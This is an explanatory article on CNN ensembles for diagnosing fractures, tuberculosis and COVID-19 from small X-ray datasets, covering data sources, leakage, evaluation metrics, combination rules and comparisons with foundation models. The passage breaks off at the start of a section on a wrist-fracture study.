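# CNN ensembles for X-ray diagnosis on small datasets, and what their reported accuracy shows about clinical reliability

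## From an X-ray image to an accuracy figure

A CNN ensemble for X-ray diagnosis combines several convolutional neural networks (CNNs) to predict whether a radiograph shows a particular disease or injury. Each network, called a member of the ensemble, learns image filters from labelled examples and outputs a score for each diagnosis. A further rule, often a simple average, combines the members' scores into one prediction. Researchers have built such ensembles for fractures, tuberculosis and COVID-19, typically from a few hundred or a few thousand images, and they report accuracies of 80% to 99%. How much such a figure tells a clinician about the next patient depends a good deal on where the images came from and what exactly it measures.

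### Where the images come from

Studies often use the same few public collections. The two for tuberculosis are small and were released together in 2014. The Shenzhen set has 662 frontal chest images, 336 with signs of tuberculosis and 326 normal, according to *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020). *Respiratory Disease Detection*, a 2026 review, reports that the images come from routine outpatient care at a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and that some are of children. The Montgomery set has only 138 images, 58 of them with tuberculosis. They come from the tuberculosis control programme of Montgomery County, Maryland, according to *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection*.

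ChestX-ray14 is far larger, with 112,120 frontal images, all from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, used software to search the existing radiology reports for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lung, rather than asking radiologists to label the images. Two annotators then marked up 900 reports by hand. About 94% of the findings that the software listed were correct, and it caught about 94% of those that the annotators had marked. This comparison only tests whether the labels match the written reports, so a label counted as correct can still be wrong about the patient.

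The GitHub COVID-19 collection went online in mid-February 2020. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, published that March by its creators, Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020), describes 123 frontal X-rays gathered from websites and publications. The collection grew quickly, so its size differs from study to study. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) uses 408 images from 262 patients. By September 2020 the collection held 679 frontal images of 412 people from 26 countries, according to a fuller paper with the same main title by Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020). Its creators extracted many images from PDF files and had no control over what had happened to them between the hospital archive and the page. They call the collection "very biased and unbalanced" as a benchmark. It also contains hardly any healthy lungs. Garcia Santa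 Cruz and colleagues counted 20 images without findings among about 650. Developers who need healthy examples have to get them elsewhere, and many have used ChestX-ray14.

Fracture sets often come from a single hospital. Most of the large chest collections also each come from one institution or health system, as Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*.

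### From pixels to a label

In *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray*, Qin, Hu and Jing (2026) trained nine CNNs on the Shenzhen images and tested them on the Montgomery images. Their procedure is typical, and tracing one radiograph through it is enough to show how it works.

The original Shenzhen image measures roughly 3,000 by 3,000 pixels. Qin and colleagues shrink it to 224 by 224, the input size their networks require, which leaves about one pixel for every 180. They also convert the grey image to three colour channels, because the networks were designed for colour photographs. Shrinking the image reduces computation, but the signs of disease on a chest X-ray are often small, and Rafferty and Rajan warn that reduced resolution can obscure nodules and fine markings in the lung.

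The image is now a grid of brightness values. As Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain in *Convolutional neural networks*, the program then applies a filter, a small grid of numbers, typically three by three. It lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each filter value by the brightness beneath it, and adds up the nine products. If the filter's left column is all −1, its middle column all 0 and its right column all 1, the sum is zero on a patch of even brightness. On a patch that jumps from 50 on the left to 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450, so this filter responds to vertical edges. Sliding it across the whole image gives a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever such an edge occurs.

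The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and after many layers the features can correspond to textures or shapes instead of edges. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get one number, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. It turns a z of 0 into 0.5 and a z of 2 into 0.88. Qin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so an image that scores 0.88 gets the label "tuberculosis". The arithmetic does not guarantee that 88 of every 100 people with that score have the disease, even though the score looks like a probability.

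Nobody writes the filters by hand. Training starts with some set of values and measures how wrong the resulting scores are by means of a loss function. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gave to the correct answer. A tuberculosis image that scores 0.88 costs 0.13, and one that scores 0.12 costs 2.12. The training program works out how the loss would change with each filter value or weight w, and moves each a small step in the direction that lowers it:

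w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, and the learning rate α sets the step size. Qin and colleagues ran through their training images 30 times in this way.

### Learning from few images

A CNN can have millions of adjustable parameters, too many for a few hundred images to determine. The network can fit peculiarities of the training images that don't help it classify new ones, which is called overfitting. All nine of Qin and colleagues' networks scored almost perfectly on their training images, which shows only that the networks had enough capacity to fit those images.

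Small projects therefore usually start from an already trained network rather than from random values. The training set is ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The network's early filters detect edges and simple textures, which also occur in X-rays. The developer replaces the last layer, because it sorts pictures into the ImageNet categories, which are of no use for diagnosis. In a study of dental X-rays, *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, Rahman and Bagci (2026) first trained only the new layer and then adjusted the last block of the old network at a tenth of the learning rate.

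This head start is popular, but studies disagree about how much it helps. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, trained ResNet50 on 75,312 ChestX-ray14 images, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The average AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.803 with the ImageNet start and 0.751 with the random start. Raghu and colleagues, in *Transfusion* (2019), had found no significant difference on two medical tasks, and wrote that this held even with very little data. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) interprets their results as more favourable to pretraining, noting that their largest model did benefit from it when data were scarce. Small X-ray projects usually combine large standard networks with scarce data, so ImageNet is a sensible default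 for them, though it isn't guaranteed to help.

Pretraining on medical images is better only when they closely match the images in the task. On dental X-rays, Rahman and Bagci got worse results from a network pretrained on chest X-rays than from the same design pretrained on ImageNet. Krones gave a small transformer, another type of network, an extra round of pretraining on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and its AUC on ChestX-ray14 rose from 0.778 to 0.804.

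The other common remedy is augmentation, or altering the training images at random so that the network never trains on quite the same picture twice. Qin and colleagues rotated each image by up to 15 degrees, flipped some left to right, cropped them and varied the brightness. They put the equivalent size of their training set at 662 × 30 = 19,860 images. This overstates the training data, because about a fifth of the 662 images were not in the training set, and a rotated copy adds no new patient or new form of the disease. Some alterations also change the anatomy, as when flipping a chest image puts the heart on the wrong side. Rahman and Bagci did not flip their dental images because they wanted to preserve clinically meaningful orientation.

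### Keeping the test separate

A network can score almost perfectly on its training images, so developers must use other images to test what it has learned. In the standard division that Yamashita and colleagues describe, the network learns from a training set, and the developers use a validation set to compare versions and choose settings. Ideally, they use the test set only once, at the very end. The validation set cannot also serve as the test set, because every choice based on it fits the model a little more closely to those images. Qin and colleagues held back 20% of the Shenzhen images as an "internal test" set but also used it to monitor training, so their Montgomery results are more informative.

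In medicine, "validation" usually means what machine-learning researchers call testing. An internal test set consists of held-out images from the same source as the training images. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a source not used to build it.

A small dataset leaves few images for testing. *Application of deep learning methods in the classification of normal and pneumonia*, a 2026 study from one centre, used one X-ray from each of 500 patients, with 350 for training, 75 for validation and 75 for testing. Classifying one more or one fewer test image correctly changes the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

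When patients have several images each, the developer has to put all of a patient's images in the same set. Otherwise the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and a network can recognise people from their X-rays. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) describes a network that correctly judged whether two chest X-rays came from the same person in 95.55% of cases, and could do so even when the images were taken ten or more years apart. If a patient's January X-ray is in the training set with the label "pneumonia" and the February one is in the test set with the same label, the network can classify the second correctly by recognising the ribcage.

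Wang and colleagues divided ChestX-ray14 by patient, with roughly 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Many other studies do not split by patient, or do not report whether they did. A 2026 review, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, could confirm a split by patient in only four of 16 publications on dental X-rays. In *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026) split four public datasets by image because they could not easily tell which images belonged to the same patient, and they warn that this may have inflated their accuracies.

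### Counting the errors

VGG19, the best of Qin and colleagues' single networks on the Montgomery images, reached an accuracy of 82.6%. Together with the other published rates, this fixes the four counts behind it:

| | Tuberculosis (58 people) | No tuberculosis (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Network flags the image | 46 true positives (TP) | 12 false positives (FP) |
| Network clears the image | 12 false negatives (FN) | 68 true negatives (TN) |

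Accuracy is the share of all images that the network labels correctly, here 114 of 138. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it ignores the true negatives.

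Accuracy treats every error alike. Suppose two other networks, A and B, invented for comparison, also got 114 of the 138 images right:

| Measure | Calculation | VGG19 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients missed | FN | 12 | 2 | 22 |
| Healthy people flagged | FP | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 79.3% | 96.6% | 62.1% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 85.0% | 72.5% | 97.5% |
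| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 79.3% | 71.8% | 94.7% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 85.0% | 96.7% | 78.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 79.3% | 82.4% | 75.0% |

A and B have the same accuracy, but B misses eleven times as many people with tuberculosis. A screening programme that can offer a confirmatory test to everyone it flags would probably choose A. Several of the measures coincide for VGG19 only because it made 12 false positives and 12 false negatives. The predictive values also depend on how common the disease is among the people tested, and 42% of the Montgomery images show tuberculosis, a far higher share than a screening programme would normally find.

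When a disease is rare in the data, accuracy can be close to meaningless. Wang and colleagues list 1,353 images labeled "pneumonia" among the 112,120 in ChestX-ray14. A program that labeled every image "no pneumonia" would be 98.8% accurate but would miss all 1,353.

All of these measures depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes a network flag more people, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. AUC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. The Montgomery set allows 58 × 80 = 4,640 pairs of one diseased and one healthy person, and VGG19's AUC of 0.853 means that the diseased person had the higher score in about 3,960 of them. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing networks, but Rafferty and Rajan object that it hides the threshold a clinic would have to use, and with it the unequal harms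 of a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics. In an extreme case, NASNetLarge, another of Qin and colleagues' nine networks, had an AUC of 0.704 on the Montgomery images, clearly better than guessing, but an F1 of zero, because at the threshold of 0.5 it flagged none of the 58 people with tuberculosis.

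## How an ensemble combines its networks, and how much that gains

A developer who has trained several networks can keep the best one or combine them all. Combining them takes more computing, because every network must process every image. But if the networks make different mistakes, the ones that are right can outweigh the one that is wrong. The gain depends partly on the rule for combining their scores, but mostly on how often the networks are wrong on the same images.

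### Four rules for combining scores

Suppose three networks, A, B and C, score one ankle X-ray for a fracture and output 0.45, 0.40 and 0.95. The threshold is 0.5. The four usual rules, with made-up weights where a rule needs them, give different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | no, no, yes | 1 vote of 3 | no fracture |
| Plain average | (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.60 | fracture |
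| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.48 | no fracture |
| Stacking | z = −3 + 4 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.95 = 1.1 | sigmoid(1.1) = 0.75 | fracture |

Majority voting turns each score into a yes or a no before counting, so C's 0.95 counts the same as a 0.51. Developers usually combine an odd number of networks to avoid ties. The vote also depends on each network's threshold. NASNetLarge, for example, would have voted "no" on every Montgomery patient with tuberculosis, and the ensemble would have lost any information in that network's scores.

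A plain average takes into account how high or low each network's score is, and it needs no data for fitting weights because it has none. It assumes that the networks' scores are on a comparable scale. A network whose training gave extra weight to diseased images tends to output higher scores for every patient, and it can dominate the average. *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (Seelaboyina and Khan, 2026) tested calibrated averaging, which uses validation images to rescale each network's scores before averaging them.

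A weighted average gives more influence to the networks that did well on the validation images. This is sensible only if those images resemble the ones the ensemble will later classify. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) compared weighted and plain averages of six brain MRI networks. The weighted average, fitted on internal data, put 71% of the weight on one network. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 78.3% on an outside dataset, while the plain average held at 95.0%.

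Stacking trains a second model on the members' scores. This is often a logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid function. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1 and can be negative. The constant shifts all outputs up or down, which can correct for members whose scores are all too low.

### Why a stacker needs images its members have not seen

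A stacker learns how much to rely on each network from that network's past scores, so those scores have to reflect how the network performs on new patients, which scores on the training images do not. All nine of Qin and colleagues' networks were almost perfect on the training images, so a stacker fitted on those images could not have distinguished the best from the worst.

A stacker can also favour the wrong network if it is fitted on the same images the networks were trained on. Suppose network A has memorised its training images and gets all of them right, but only 70% of new ones. Network B gets 85% of the training images right and 80% of new ones. The stacker would favour A, because A makes no errors on the training images.

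The simplest remedy is to fit the stacker on a validation set. If there are too few images for that, developers can divide the training patients into groups, for example five. They train each member on four groups, record its scores for the fifth, and repeat until every patient has a score from a network that never trained on that patient. The stacker learns from these out-of-fold scores, and the members then train once more on all the images. With five members, this takes 30 training runs instead of five.

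Seelaboyina and Khan used both ideas. They fitted their combination rules on the member networks' validation scores. To compare the rules fairly, they fitted each one on four-fifths of the validation patients and scored it on the rest. They then refitted the rules on all the validation data and applied them once to the test images.

Fitting a stacker on part of the test set overstates its accuracy, even if it is never scored on the images it was fitted on. Asare checked this by fitting a stacker on four-fifths of the test images and scoring it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. It reached 97.5% accuracy, against 95.8% for a stacker fitted on validation images. The first stacker had adapted to the mix of images in the test folder, which a hospital could not do in advance.

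Stacking is also harder on small datasets because there are fewer validation images for fitting the stacker. A logistic regression on five members has six numbers to fit, which is manageable. Seelaboyina and Khan's most elaborate stacker predicted each finding from every member's scores for all 14 findings, so it had 5 × 14 + 1 = 71 numbers to fit per finding. They had 8,536 validation images, while the single-centre pneumonia study with 500 patients had 75 validation images.

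### Which rule does best

In *Comparing Stacking Ensemble Techniques to Improve Musculoskeletal Fracture Image Classification*, Kandel, Castelli and Popovič (2021) compared the rules on MURA, a public collection of 40,005 bone X-rays from the shoulder to the fingers, each labelled normal or abnormal. They adapted five ImageNet-pretrained CNNs to each of seven body parts and trained each network ten times. Their main measure was kappa, which measures how well the predicted labels agree with the true ones, corrected for chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the result for the best of the eight stackers they trained on the members' scores.

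| Body part | Best single CNN | Plain average | Best stacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 0.630 | 0.666 | 0.661 |
| Elbow | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.676 |
| Wrist | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.651 |
| Shoulder | 0.464 | 0.488 | 0.505 |
| Forearm | 0.559 | 0.572 | 0.620 |
| Finger | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.486 |
| Hand | 0.436 | 0.419 | 0.503 |

Plain averaging beat the best single network on every body part except the hand. Weighting the members by their kappa scores changed little, and majority voting was slightly worse than plain averaging on every body part. Stacking did best on four body parts. The last column somewhat overstates its advantage, because it shows only the best of eight stackers, but on forearms, fingers and hands all eight beat all three simpler rules. Kandel and colleagues do not specify which images they trained the stackers on, so it is hard to judge how much of these gains would hold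 for new patients.

The ensemble's reported advantage over individual networks is 10% on average. Picking the best combination rule for each body part after seeing the results gives a matching figure, an average relative rise in kappa of 10.4% over the best single network. Plain averaging alone raised kappa by 4.3%.

On ChestX-ray14, Seelaboyina and Khan found no clear benefit from stacking. Their 71-number stacker did not beat calibrated averaging in any of six comparisons. A simpler stacker used only the members' scores for the finding being predicted. Its AUC was slightly higher than the plain average's on the test images (0.818 against 0.814), but the plain average scored higher on the validation images, which a developer has to use to choose between the two.

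Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Kappa depends on the threshold, so a stacker can raise it by shifting scores that all run too low or too high, which leaves AUC unchanged. If that is the explanation, a developer could get much of the same benefit by averaging the scores and then choosing a better threshold on validation images. For a small dataset, the plain average is the natural starting point, and a more complicated rule should replace it only if it performs better on images used to fit neither.

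### Why the gain levels off

To see what averaging can and cannot remove, suppose the whole project were repeated many times, each time with a new sample of training images from the same source and new random starting values. A member's score for a given X-ray would then vary. Let σ² be the variance, assumed to be the same for every member, and let ρ be the correlation between two members' deviations from their mean scores. This correlation is 1 if the two members always deviate together and 0 if their deviations have no linear relationship.

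The variance of the average of M scores has M terms of size σ², one for each member, and M(M − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair:

variance of the average = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Only the second part of the result shrinks as M grows. The next table gives the remaining variance as a share of σ²:

| Correlation ρ | 1 member | 5 members | 25 members | No limit |
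|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

With a correlation of 0.8, five members remove 16% of the variance, and adding more can't raise that above 20%. Networks trained on the same few hundred images and labels, often starting from the same ImageNet weights, are likely to be closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

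Averaging also leaves any error that all members share. If the members' scores centre on 0.3 for an image that ought to score 1, they are 0.7 too low on average, and so is the ensemble. Writing b for this shared error, the expected squared error of the ensemble's score is

b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

All the networks in an ensemble can make the same error if the training labels are wrong, if shrinking the image erases a hairline fracture, or if they have all learned to treat a feature of the data source as a sign of disease. In Asare's benchmark, all six networks misclassified the same 52 of 1,600 scans. Even a rule that chose the answer of a correct network whenever there was one would have reached only 96.75% accuracy.

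With plain averaging, the squared error of the averaged score is never larger than the average of the members' squared errors. It can still be larger than the best member's. On Kandel and colleagues' hand X-rays, the average did worse than the best network, though the measure there was kappa, not squared error. A majority vote can be less accurate than the average member. If five independent members each have a 40% chance of labelling a difficult image correctly, the majority is right only 32% of the time. *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026), a study of early Parkinson's disease on brain scans, cautions that on very small samples an ensemble can amplify overfitting if all its members have picked up similar spurious patterns.

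Even so, members can differ enough to help when images are few. Brigato and Iocchi (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets*, compared ensembles of small networks with single larger ones that needed about the same amount of computing. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they trained 20 small networks that differed only in their random starting values. The comparison here is with the better of two larger networks:

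| Training images per category | Ensemble of 20 | Better single network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 32.1% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| 250 | 76.9% | 74.8% |

The gains of two to four percentage points are useful and required no extra computing, but they did not appear on every dataset. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 30 images of each, an ensemble of five networks did slightly worse than a published single network. Brigato and Iocchi also trained all their networks from scratch, whereas most small X-ray projects start from ImageNet weights. Networks that start from the same weights may differ less, in which case averaging them would remove less error.

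### Five networks and 596 ankle cases

Kitamura, Chung and Moore (2019), in *Ankle Fracture Detection Utilizing a Convolutional Neural Network Ensemble*, tested an ensemble under conditions similar to those of many X-ray projects, except that they too trained from scratch. They searched radiology reports at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to find 298 normal and 298 fractured ankles, and a radiologist and a radiology resident checked that the images agreed with the reports. They set aside 40 normal and 40 fractured cases, each with a frontal, an oblique and a lateral view. The remaining cases gave them 1,441 single views for training.

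The five networks were Inception V3, two versions of ResNet and two versions of Xception. On single views they reached accuracies of 70%, 73%, 72%, 75% and 75%, a mean of 73%. If each were right 73% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of the five would be right when three, four or five of them were:

10 × 0.73³ × 0.27² + 5 × 0.73⁴ × 0.27 + 0.73⁵ = 0.284 + 0.383 + 0.207 = 0.874

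The real ensemble reached 76%, one point above its best member and three points above its average member. If the members' errors had been independent, the gain over the average member would have been 14 points.

A crude model can estimate how strongly the networks' errors were correlated. Suppose all five networks are right or wrong together on a share s of the images and err independently on the rest. The majority vote then has an accuracy of 0.73s + 0.874(1 − s), which equals 0.76 when s is about 0.79, or roughly four images in five. The true pattern was surely less tidy, but any explanation of the 76% accuracy requires strongly correlated errors.

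There are several reasons to expect the networks to make the same errors. All five were trained on the same 1,441 views, reduced to 300 by 300 pixels. The second ResNet and the second Xception differed from the first versions only by an auxiliary output and a dropout layer, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Some fractures are also hard to see from one angle. If a lateral view does not show the break, all five networks will probably miss it.

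Another angle can supply what another network cannot. When Kitamura and colleagues let the three views of each ankle vote as well, the ensemble's accuracy rose to 81%:

| | One view | Three views |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 75% | 78% |
| All five networks | 76% | 81% |

Adding four networks to the best single-view network gained one percentage point, adding two views gained three, and doing both gained six. The test set had only 80 cases, so the difference between 78% and 81% is three patients, and the exact contribution of each change is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that extra views would help more, since radiologists also ask for several views. A developer who has unused views of each patient should probably use them before training more networks.

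Kitamura and colleagues considered their 81% accuracy consistent with earlier work that used much more data, including a pretrained network that reached 83% after training on about 256,000 wrist, hand and ankle X-rays. The studies used different images and test sets, so this comparison cannot show that an ensemble makes up for a lack of data. Another study they cite reached 97% on hip fractures with about 53,000 cases. Kitamura and colleagues thought that 5,000 to 10,000 ankle cases would probably have raised their own accuracy.

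### One foundation model against five networks

An ensemble combines predictions from several networks trained on the same limited images. A foundation model benefits from a very large image collection, on which developers pretrain it before adapting it to the task. In November 2026, Seelaboyina and Khan asked whether an ensemble is still worth using when a foundation model is available for chest X-rays.

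Seelaboyina and Khan trained five ImageNet-pretrained networks to detect 14 findings, using 77,988 images from ChestX-ray14. Two were CNNs (ResNet18 and DenseNet121), two were transformers, and one was a hybrid. The foundation model was EVA-X-S, a small transformer. Its developers had pretrained it on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays by hiding parts of each image and training the network to fill them in. Seelaboyina and Khan adapted it to the same 14 findings and tested all the models on 25,596 images from 2,797 other patients.

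The plain average of the five ImageNet networks had a mean AUC of 0.814 over the 14 findings, compared with 0.808 for DenseNet121, the best member. The gain before rounding was 0.0064, with a 95% interval of 0.0034 to 0.0094, so it was probably real. But it was tiny. Among 1,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, the ensemble would rank about six more pairs correctly than DenseNet121. Seelaboyina and Khan had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as negligible, and this one is barely larger. The ensemble's F1 was marginally lower than DenseNet121's.

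EVA-X-S alone reached an AUC of 0.828, which is 0.0136 above the ensemble (interval 0.0098 to 0.0178). It had a tenth as many parameters and took 0.23 milliseconds per image, against 1.81 for the ensemble's networks added together. That time difference hardly matters to a hospital, so the higher AUC is more important.

Adding the five networks to the foundation model, EVA-X-S, did not improve it either. A plain average of all six lowered the AUC to 0.822. Pairing EVA-X-S with DenseNet121 alone, both trained the same way, changed the AUC by a negligible 0.0013.

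The result depends heavily on how the networks were trained. EVA-X-S had used settings close to those its own developers recommend, while the five ImageNet networks had used a different set, with extra weight on diseased images and a technique that blends pairs of training images. Seelaboyina and Khan therefore also trained each side with the other's recipe:

| Mean AUC on the test images | ImageNet networks' recipe | Foundation model's recipe |
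|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Five ImageNet networks, averaged | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| EVA-X-S | 0.798 | 0.828 |

With the ImageNet networks' training recipe, EVA-X-S fell to 0.798, 0.0166 below the ensemble. With its own recipe, it scored higher than the ensemble under either recipe. The ensemble was much less sensitive to the choice of recipe. A study that trained every network with the first recipe, which might look like the fairest design, would have found the ensemble better. The foundation model is better here if the developer adapts it well, but a small team without the data to compare recipes could easily adapt it badly.

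Training also broke down for one member, a transformer called ViT-B/16, under the first recipe and left it with an AUC of 0.705. Seelaboyina and Khan kept it in the ensemble because they had fixed the line-up in advance. Replacing it with a stable version raised the ensemble's AUC to 0.817, still 0.011 behind. Even with the bad member, the plain average beat the other four, which is a good result for the ensemble.

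A more serious objection is that EVA-X was pretrained on images from the same hospital as the test images. Its 520,000 pretraining images included many unlabelled ones from ChestX-ray14. Its developers report that they left out the test images, but Seelaboyina and Khan could not verify this. All the results come from that hospital, so some of the advantage might disappear at another one.

### The same comparison with few images

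Seelaboyina and Khan's training set, drawn from ChestX-ray14, was more than 100 times the size of the whole Shenzhen collection, so their result does not settle which approach is better with a few hundred images. Scarce data make individual networks less stable, and averaging reduces that kind of error. But scarce data also make it more helpful to start from a network that already has useful X-ray features.

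Two recent studies tested foundation models with few labels, but compared them with single networks, not ensembles. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) took 21 findings from MIMIC-CXR, a large public chest X-ray collection, and trained on between 5 and 1,000 positive cases of each, with five negative cases for every positive one. They compared three chest X-ray foundation models with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. For rib fractures, with all the available training cases, ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.60 and the foundation models had 0.73, 0.89 and 0.87. For collarbone fractures, ResNet-50 had 0.56 and the foundation models had 0.69, 0.74 and 0.73. However, one foundation model, RAD-DINO, did worse than ResNet-50 on fluid in the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and spinal deformities.

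These differences are far larger than any ensemble's gain in the studies above, but the design favours the foundation models. Nechaev and colleagues froze each pretrained network and trained only a new final layer. Features learned from everyday photographs usually need more adjustment than that, so a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way would probably have come closer. The foundation models may also have benefited from pretraining on the hospital's images. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) notes that RAD-DINO's documentation lists MIMIC-CXR among its pretraining data. Nechaev and colleagues reply that the models never trained on the labels used in the test, which rules out memorised answers but not an advantage from the images themselves.

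Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this overlap in *A generalizable large-scale foundation model for musculoskeletal radiographs*. They pretrained a model, SKELEX, on about 1.3 million bone X-rays from Seoul National University Hospital and kept public datasets out of the pretraining so that they could use them for testing. On one public bone tumour dataset, SKELEX reached an AUC of 0.903 with 10% of the labelled training images. ResNet-101, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet, reached the same figure only with all of them. With all the labelled images, SKELEX reached 0.954.

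The tumour result is probably the best evidence so far that pretraining on X-rays can make up for scarce labels. The lead of 0.05 with all the labels is about eight times what averaging five networks gained on ChestX-ray14. But SKELEX did especially well on tumours. Over all 12 tasks Kim and colleagues tried, including fracture detection, it averaged only 2.4% better than ResNet-101. A good ensemble might match that, though nobody in these studies trained one for comparison.

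A foundation model also has to suit the images. In the dental comparison by Rahman and Bagci, chest X-ray pretraining gave an average F1 of 0.937, compared with 0.979 for ImageNet pretraining. If no foundation model covers the body part, a plain average of a few ImageNet-pretrained networks is still reasonable, with an expected gain of a few percentage points at most.

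## What studies of fractures, tuberculosis and COVID-19 report

Studies of CNN ensembles often report accuracies well above 90%. Combining networks adds so little that most of such a score must come from the images, how the developers divided them, or the measure they chose. The fracture ensembles described here date from 2021 to 2023, the tuberculosis ensembles from 2020 to 2026, and the COVID-19 ensemble from 2022.

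### Drawing a box around a wrist fracture

*Fracture Detection in Wrist X-ray Images Using Deep Learning-Based Object Detection Models* (Hardalaç, Uysal and colleagues, 2022) used 542 wrist X-rays from 275 emergency patients at Gazi University Hospital in Ankara. The same machine took all the images, and every image shows at least one fracture of the radius or ulna, the two forearm bones. Hardalaç and colleagues trained ten detectors, networks that draw a box around each suspected fracture and give the box a score. They used 434 images for training, 54 for validation and 54 for testing, and put all of a patient's images in the same set.

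Weighted boxes fusion combined the detectors into five ensembles, then combined those five into a final one, WFD-C. The method merges overlapping boxes into an average box, giving high-scoring boxes more influence. WFD-C had an average precision of 0.864 on the test images, against 0.754 for the best single detector, PAA.

An average precision of 0.864 is calculated from the boxes the detector draws around fractures, so it does not mean that 86% of the diagnoses were right. A box counts as a hit here if the area it shares with the doctors' box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box sits 30 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 7,000 pixels and the combined area is 13,000, a ratio of 0.54, so the box is a hit. At 40 pixels the ratio drops to 0.43. The box is then a false positive, and the fracture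 also counts as missed unless another box hits it.

Average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes. Suppose there are four fractures and the detector draws four boxes. From highest score to lowest, they are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. The share of boxes so far that are correct is 1 at the first hit, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth fracture, which contributes 0. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69.

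No formula converts this average precision into an accuracy. Accuracy includes true negatives, which are healthy images correctly classified as healthy. A detector's true negatives would be all the places where it correctly drew no box, and these can't be counted because each image has endless possible boxes. The Gazi collection also has no healthy wrists, so a program that always answered "fracture" would classify every image correctly, yet it would have no average precision because it draws no boxes. A detector with a high average precision on these images could still raise false alarms on many healthy wrists, which this test would not reveal.

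The other published error rates show the ensemble's benefit more clearly. At each model's best score threshold, PAA found 40 of the 56 fractures in the test images and WFD-C found 48, and each drew nine false boxes. WFD-C's boxes fitted the fractures less tightly, but that matters little to a doctor who only needs to know where to look.

Eight extra fractures is a large gain for an ensemble, but it may not all carry over to new patients. Hardalaç and colleagues tried more than 55,000 combinations of detectors and weights, and they do not specify which images they used to choose the best ones. The headline figure also depends heavily on which 54 images are used for testing. In a second test that adds the 54 validation images to the 54 test images, WFD-C's average precision falls to 0.709 and PAA's to 0.629, so the ensemble still leads, but by less.

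### Deciding whether a bone is broken

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied far more patients in *Deep learning assisted diagnosis system* and included wrists without fractures. They collected 6,536 X-rays of 3,240 adults at Union Hospital in Wuhan, half of them with a fracture of the distal radius (the wrist end of the bone) and half with a sprain or carpal tunnel syndrome. They used 70% of the patients for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Their three networks are also detectors, but each labels the wrist as fractured or normal and the ensemble takes a majority vote, so ordinary accuracy can be calculated.

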